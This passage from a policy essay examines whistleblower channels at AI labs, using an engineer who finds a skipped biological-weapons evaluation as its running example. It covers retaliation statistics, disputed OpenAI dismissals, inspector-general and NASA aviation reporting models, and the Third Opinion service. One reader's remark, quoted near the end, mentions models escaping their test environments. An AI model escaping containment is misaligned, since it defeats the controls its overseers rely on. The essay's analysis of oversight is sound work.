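The first comes from the SEC's figures on whistleblower awards for fiscal year 2021, but it describes a smaller group than "successful cases" suggests. About 60% of award recipients that year were current or former insiders of the company they reported. Of those insiders, more than 75% had raised their concerns internally or knew that a supervisor or compliance officer was already aware of the problem, which is about 45% of all recipients. Some of the outsiders, such as investors, had no employer to tell.

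The share of successful insiders who went to their company first was higher in earlier years, at more than 80%, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

The SEC's rules push the figure up. National Law Review's *Ethics Survey Underscores Challenges that Corporate Whistleblowers Face* explains that employees whose main job is compliance or internal audit usually have to report internally and wait 120 days before going to the SEC. Cleary Gottlieb adds that anyone who reports internally first may receive a larger award. An engineer who reports a dangerous model cannot expect an award, and so lacks this incentive, unless the company has also broken securities law.

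AIWI expects the share to be at least as high in AI, because companies know much more about their technology than regulators do. That guess is reasonable, since an employee who wants someone to understand a strange test result will probably start with a colleague.

The 75% figure also cannot show how often internal channels fail, because it covers only people who went on to the SEC and won. If an employee reported a problem and her company fixed it, she would have had no reason to contact the SEC and would not be counted.

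### Why the 95% figure does not measure risk

The second statistic probably does not come from the SEC. The closest match is in *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* (2024), a working paper by Stephen Kohn, one of the lawyers in the OpenAI complaint, and staff at his firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. They examined eight years of retaliation cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts and reported that internal whistleblowers accounted for "over 90%" of them. In January 2026, AIWI itself cited this paper and gave the figure as over 90%.

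Kohn, Petit and colleagues conclude in *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections* that people who report internally face higher rates of retaliation than those who go to the government. But their figure is the share of retaliation cases that began with an internal report, which does not support that conclusion. An employee deciding where to report needs to know the share of internal reports that lead to retaliation, and calculating it requires a count of everyone who reported, including those who were not punished.

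Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing. Of these, 950 tell their employer and 50 tell only a regulator.

| | Told their employer | Told only a regulator | Share of retaliation cases that began internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who report | 950 | 50 | |
| Punished, if the risk is 10% for both groups | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| Punished, if the risk is 10% for the first group and 20% for the second | 95 | 10 | 90% |

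Internal reports lead to most of the cases because most people report internally. In the second row, they lead to 95% of the cases even though both routes are equally risky. In the third, they lead to 90% even though going to the regulator is twice as risky.

Internal reporting may still be the riskier choice. A manager who receives a complaint often knows who made it, while a regulator can keep the report secret from the company. But the court cases cannot show how large the difference is. They also leave out employees who never sued, perhaps because they could not afford a lawyer or had accepted a settlement.

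Kohn, whose firm represents whistleblowers, used the finding to argue that Congress should extend Dodd-Frank's protection to people who report only inside their company. His argument does not depend on which route is more dangerous. If thousands of employees tell their employers first, and one of the main laws does not protect them when they do, many people are exposed to retaliation.

The National Business Ethics Survey comes closer to measuring the risk because it included all respondents who had reported wrongdoing. About 29 of every 100 workers had reported something, and 22% of those, or about six, said they had experienced retaliation for it. Of the workers who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, 46% gave fear of retaliation as a reason.

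These are workers' own accounts from 2011, and the published summary does not separate internal from external reports. Some respondents may have blamed their report for a bad performance review they would have received anyway. Still, 22% is far below 95%, and an employee who believed she had a 95% chance of being punished would almost certainly not report.

The survey also suggests that employees use hotlines to report only a small share of the retaliation they experience. Complaints of retaliation made up 1.2% of the reports in NAVEX's 2026 data. The two sources cover different people in different years, but someone who felt punished for her first report might understandably decide against making a second.

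### What AI labs have disclosed about use

None of the labs publishes regular statistics on its channel, but AIWI says that during a review with METR, Anthropic informally provided some information about how much its staff use the system. AIWI found that OpenAI's January 2026 policy does not mention measuring how well its system works or regularly reporting its use to the board, employees or the public. Outsiders therefore cannot compare either company with the benchmark of about one report per 100 employees.

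Nobody has published a representative survey of lab employees either. The nearest substitute is AIWI's interviews with insiders, who doubted whether reporting would accomplish anything. One expected using an official channel to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" and thought the company was unlikely to do anything as open as dismissal.

If many employees share that expectation, retaliation at the labs will be hard to measure. A researcher whose manager stops inviting her to planning meetings, or gives her less computing power for her experiments, may never file a complaint that would be counted. She may not be sure that her report was the cause. An anonymous survey could at least show how common such suspicions are.

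### Disputed dismissals at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, lost his job at OpenAI in April 2024. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June, he said he had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He said that he sent the memo to members of the board after a serious security incident, and that the company gave him a formal warning for doing so.

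OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said the leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing sensitive details. He also said the company told him the security memo was the reason it was firing him instead of giving him another warning.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

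Under both accounts, the company may have had a legitimate complaint about the document. The dispute is over whether it would have dismissed him if he had never written the memo. A judge would ask the same question in the payments clerk's case. The company's treatment of similar employees would be useful evidence. The Information reported that OpenAI dismissed a second researcher over alleged leaks at the same time. If that researcher had shared comparable material and had never complained about security, the company's account would be more credible. Too little is publicly known about either dismissal to make the comparison.

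Aschenbrenner had also written to the board under his own name. The anonymous Integrity Line did not open until the month he left, so the case does not show how the company treats people who use it.

The second dispute is over OpenAI's January 2026 dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, the head of its product policy team, who had objected to a product launch. The Wall Street Journal reported that the product was an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, and that she had worried about its effects on users. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She denies the discrimination.

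The timing fits both her critics' account and her supporters', because a senior manager may be involved in a personnel complaint and a policy dispute in the same month. OpenAI's file on the discrimination complaint would help establish which account is right, especially if it shows when the colleague complained and whether the company had dismissed other managers for similar conduct. Companies rarely release such files, partly to protect the people who complained.

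Two disputed cases cannot show how often OpenAI punishes employees who raise concerns. The public is much more likely to hear from a person who loses her job than from one whose manager thanks her and fixes the problem. It is also unlikely to hear from anyone who settled privately and agreed not to discuss it. But the two cases can still frighten current employees. They read about a colleague who objected and was then dismissed, and they cannot check the company's explanation before deciding whether to report something themselves.

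## What AI labs could take from the inspector general model

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab is compiling the test results for a model released last week. The lab's safety framework requires it to evaluate whether each new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but she can't find any results for that evaluation. The head of testing tells her that the previous model's results were close enough. She thinks her colleagues skipped a required step, and she wants someone to look into it.

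An engineer at a federal agency has a similar problem. Her office put a new flood warning system into service without a test that agency rules require, and her manager says an earlier version passed. Both engineers can report their concerns anonymously, but what happens after they report is different.

### Who the recipient answers to

The federal engineer's complaint goes to an inspector general, who is independent of her manager and also answers to Congress. The office has less protection from the president, as the 2025 dismissals showed. It may also refer her complaint to her agency's management.

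At the lab, everyone who handles the complaint works for the company that released the model. Anthropic lets staff report to another executive instead of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves releases. But that executive may report to the chief executive, who, according to Anthropic, shares the final decision on whether risk assessments are adequate.

A lab could copy the inspector general's double reporting line without waiting for a law. The person who runs its disclosure channel could report to both the chief executive and the independent directors, and the company could let only those directors dismiss that person. This would still be weaker than the federal arrangement, because directors have a duty to the company and Congress does not.

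### A legal duty or a company promise

Federal law forbids an inspector general from revealing the identity of an employee who files a complaint, unless the employee consents or disclosure is unavoidable. European Union law also requires AI labs to protect a complainant's identity. At labs in San Francisco, this protection rests mostly on company policy, so an employee whose name is leaked may have no legal claim.

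The difference is smaller in practice than it looks. The federal rule carries no penalty, and the lab engineer can use software that keeps her name from the company. Her main difficulty comes if managers guess who she is and dismiss her, because she would then need the company's records to show who suspected her. AIWI points out that OpenAI gives no assurance that it won't claim discussions of reports and investigations are covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers secret.

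A lab could agree in advance to hand over records of who knew about a complaint. It could also turn its policy into rights that employees can enforce in court, an idea that *Call on AI Companies* raises. These changes would be a small burden for a company that never retaliates.

### Wrongdoing or a disputed decision

The federal engineer alleges that her office broke a rule, which is the first item on the list of matters an inspector general may investigate. Her position would be weaker if no rule required the test and she only thought it wise. Federal whistleblower law generally does not protect disagreement with a lawful policy decision unless the employee reasonably believes the decision shows serious wrongdoing or a substantial and specific danger.

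At OpenAI, the Compliance team could accept that the head of testing made a judgment about the earlier results and close the matter without a formal investigation.

The engineer could answer that the omission broke the law. OpenAI counts any violation of AI safety law as misconduct, even an unintentional one, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. Even an honest omission could therefore qualify for a formal investigation if the evaluation is part of what the company published to satisfy SB 53. The argument fails if the evaluation appears only among the company's voluntary practices.

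Anthropic has promised to investigate any reported breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the officer who interprets that policy could conclude that the earlier results satisfied it.

| | Federal agency | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Inspector general, who reports to the agency head and Congress | Compliance team | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive |
| Confidentiality | Legal duty with an exception for unavoidable disclosure | Company promise, with a legal duty in the EU | Company process for anonymous reports, with a legal duty in the EU |
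| Response to the skipped test | The inspector general may investigate, refer or decline | Investigation if intentional or unlawful; otherwise a review | Investigation, if the Responsible Scaling Policy required the test |

A lab could avoid much of the uncertainty by separating facts from judgments. If an employee says the company broke a written promise, an investigator would find out what happened. If she says the promise itself was inadequate, experts would review it. The engineer's complaint needs both steps, because someone must confirm that the evaluation did not take place and then decide whether the older results could replace it.

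### Proposals for a recipient outside management

An outside ombudsperson would take complaints from a lab's staff without being part of its management. The "Right to Warn" letter made a similar request for anonymous reporting to an independent expert organization.

One signatory, the former OpenAI engineer William Saunders, took the request to a Senate subcommittee that September. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he asked for "a clear point of contact" and legal protection for whistleblowers, and supported an independent oversight organization. He said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. An ombudsperson who received such a warning could ask the company to prove that it had fixed the problem.

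An ombudsperson at an AI lab can verify a disclosure only if they can see the company's records. If an engineer reports that an evaluation was skipped and the head of testing denies it, an ombudsperson without access has only their two accounts to compare. Federal law gives inspectors general access to their agencies' records, but a lab would have to grant its ombudsperson access by contract.

A lab would probably pay its ombudsperson, and might replace one who caused trouble. Anthropic has already written rules against similar conflicts of interest for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and their organizations should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must approve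 the reviewers. A lab could choose its ombudsperson in the same way.

A direct line to independent directors, which AIWI found OpenAI's policy lacks, would be quicker to set up than an outside ombudsperson. Directors can also order managers to run the missing evaluation, which an ombudsperson cannot do. But Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him a formal warning for sending a security memo to board members, so a lab that creates this line should state that using it is never misconduct.

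LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* recommends that any federal law on AI whistleblowers create a hotline or designate a government office to receive reports. LawAI suggested using an agency that already handled sensitive information from AI developers, which at the time was the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. An engineer at any lab would then have one obvious place to go.

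### Consulting an expert without revealing secrets

Before she reports anything, the engineer may want to know whether reusing old results is normal. Asking an outside expert directly could reveal her identity or breach her confidentiality agreement.

A free service called Third Opinion is meant for this situation. AIWI launched it under its earlier name, OAISIS, after conversations with more than 50 people in the field. *Launching Third Opinion* describes how it works:

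1. The employee submits an anonymous question through the Tor network, which hides where a message comes from. She leaves out confidential information and anything that identifies her or her employer.
2. She and the service's staff choose suitable experts.
3. The experts agree to keep the matter confidential, and then give their opinions.
4. The staff pass the answers back through the same system. They delete the conversation when she asks or, at the latest, after 21 days of inactivity.

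The engineer might ask, "When can a developer rely on an earlier model's biological weapons evaluation instead of running a new one?" If every expert says a developer never can after a major round of training, she has a better reason to report, but if they say the practice is common, she may decide to talk to the head of testing again.

The experts can tell an employee what good practice is, but not whether her lab followed it, because they cannot see the lab's test results. A more detailed question would get a more useful answer but make her easier to identify. The service warns that a court could force it to hand over conversations it has not yet deleted.

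### Publishing results

AIWI's proposal for published statistics includes the rate of retaliation and how satisfied complainants are with the process.

Inspectors general are only a partial model for public reporting, because the law does not require them to say how many complaints they received or closed without action. A lab could do better by publishing those numbers for safety complaints, along with how often a complaint delayed a release or led to a new test. Employees could then see whether complaints like theirs had changed anything.

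Someone outside the company should check the figures. Anthropic already commissions a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it has followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The reviewers could also check whether the company investigated every report promptly, as the policy requires. They do not assess substantive outcomes, so they might confirm that an investigation took place without checking whether it reached the right conclusion.

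### How aviation collects reports

People in aviation have been able to report to an outside recipient for half a century. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a ridge on its approach to Washington's Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had been unsure how low their clearance allowed them to descend.

A United Airlines crew had been through a similar incident that October. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says United shared the information only within the company, but *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, says United had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which did not know what to do with the information.

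The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but AOPA says it had received no reports after six months. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licenses, and the pilots' union told the agency that "you cannot be the recipient of the information." The union suggested that reports go to NASA, which had no power over pilots.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for most of it, while NASA runs it and guarantees confidentiality. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* calls NASA an "honest broker".

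A report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes an incident or hazard.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. The staff include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
3. If the danger is urgent, the staff send an alert without names to an organization that can fix it.
4. An analyst may phone the person who reported to clear up details.
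5. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the person's name and the date, and keeps no copy. It later destroys the original report.
6. Selected reports enter a public database, where a generic code such as "ZZZ" can replace the name of the airport.

The returned slip is the pilot's proof that she filed a report. The FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her license if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. She must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have reported this one within 10 days of learning of it. Separately, federal regulations quoted by NASA (2016) bar the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes.

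By the end of 2023, the program had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. AOPA says that 42% of reports do not involve broken rules, so many people file without needing immunity. The program says that it has never exposed anyone's identity.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so it relies on others to act. When pilots complained of blinding glare from a solar power plant in the California desert, NASA staff issued an alert, and the plant eventually repositioned its mirrors.

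### What an AI version would lack

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed a voluntary federal hub for AI incidents that draws on the aviation system. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has a plan for the same hub. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) would let contributors reveal their identities only to the hub's staff.

In 2026, the Linux Foundation published an industry proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Member organizations would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to security concerns, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These deadlines would not help the engineer if her company decided the missing evaluation was not an incident.

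SAFE also lacks a neutral recipient. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina notes that SAFE would rely on participating organizations, with governments as "non-controlling observers". Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official who has used the aviation system, wants public institutions to help shape SAFE and argues that its lessons should be public even though individual reports are confidential.

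Immunity would also be hard to copy. The FAA licenses pilots, so it can promise not to suspend them, but nobody licenses AI testers. California could waive fines for labs that promptly report honest mistakes. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who replied to Accascina, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies such a deal after a summer of models escaping their test environments. He added that controllers can see an aircraft on radar even if the pilot reports nothing, while the public often learns of an AI incident only when the company announces it.

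Removing names also works less well in a small industry. The code "ZZZ" could stand for any of many airports, but only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks. If only one of them released a major model last week, readers would know which lab had skipped its biological weapons test. Managers there could then look for the engineer who reported it.

Even with these conditions, the aviation system would suit the head of testing better than the engineer. If he forgot the evaluation, he could report his own mistake and avoid a penalty. The engineer needs protection from her employer, which a separate law provides. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) criticizes how slowly that law works. The Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate the case of John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing.

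AI labs could most easily borrow the practice of sending many reports to one recipient. Wilson and colleagues say that several Boeing whistleblowers had each seen hazards without knowing about one another, which made it easier for the company to dismiss them one at a time. A shared recipient for AI labs might notice, for example, that engineers at three labs had all reported missing evaluations in the month before a release.

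### Leaks of secret or dangerous information

When the "Right to Warn" letter appeared, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that revealing a lab's confidential information could be dangerous even if the employee meant well. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *OpenAI #8* quotes Achiam as saying that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring its staff, and a public warning about a dangerous capability could help someone reproduce it.

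These are good arguments against unrestricted public disclosure, but they are much weaker against disclosure to a confidential recipient. LawAI thinks a secure government channel could partly meet the industry's concerns, especially if the law protected no other route. Wilson and colleagues add that the result of a safety test may not be a trade secret even if the method is. The engineer can report that her colleagues skipped an evaluation and leave out how to run it.

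A government office could still be hacked or leak information, so it should collect only the technical detail it needs. It is harder to decide what employees may do if every confidential recipient ignores them. The letter's signatories wanted companies to tolerate public disclosure at that point. Mowshowitz supported their other demands but thought this one went too far. Under his approach, an employee facing an extreme danger would have to break the rules and accept the consequences. Nobody has found a rule that protects justified public warnings and reliably discourages reckless ones.

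### Less candid debate inside the lab

Achiam also warned that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they thought those colleagues might later sabotage a launch or criticize it in public. This would be a serious loss, because safety staff are more likely to stop a team from skipping an evaluation if they are in the room when it plans the release.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic said that colleagues had sought her views on launches even though they knew she might delay them. They trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that employees can be open with a colleague who might object, though objections from a respected senior employee may be better received than those from a new engineer.

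A good internal channel may also reduce the leaks that worry product teams. Transformer's reporter, who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, writes that almost all of them tried an official channel before approaching the media. But an anonymous channel could make colleagues suspicious of each other, since anyone at a meeting might be the person who complained. No lab has published evidence on whether its channel has made discussion more or less open.

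### Complaints as weapons

An employee could report a rival's project to slow it down, or file a safety complaint because she expects to lose her job. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged similar misuse when he restricted anonymous complaints in the military.

Investigators can deal with much of this by judging the evidence instead of the motive. If the lab never ran the biological weapons evaluation, it should run it, even when the engineer dislikes the head of testing. OpenAI does not protect people who knowingly make false claims. A lab could also follow the federal principle that filing a complaint does not exempt an employee from ordinary discipline.

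Even under these rules, a sincere complaint that turns out to be wrong can do harm. The head of testing may spend weeks under suspicion, and a release may be delayed. A lab can limit the harm by keeping his name confidential too and resolving simple factual questions quickly, but it cannot eliminate it without also discouraging valid complaints.

### Recipients who cannot judge technical claims

A human resources officer or a lawyer in the attorney general's office may not know whether a missing test matters. *Call on AI Companies* describes this as a common problem with internal channels.

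The aviation system gets its expertise by employing people who have done the work. An AI office could do the same, or it could keep a list of outside experts and bring in one who has no stake in the lab concerned. Hiring would be difficult because many qualified people work for the labs or own shares in them, and a public office is unlikely to match the labs' pay. None of these proposals explains where enough independent experts would come from.

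The shortage matters less for some complaints than for others. An investigator who isn't an expert in biology could find out whether the evaluation took place, given access to the test records. But deciding whether the previous model's results were an adequate substitute would take someone who understands both models and the test.
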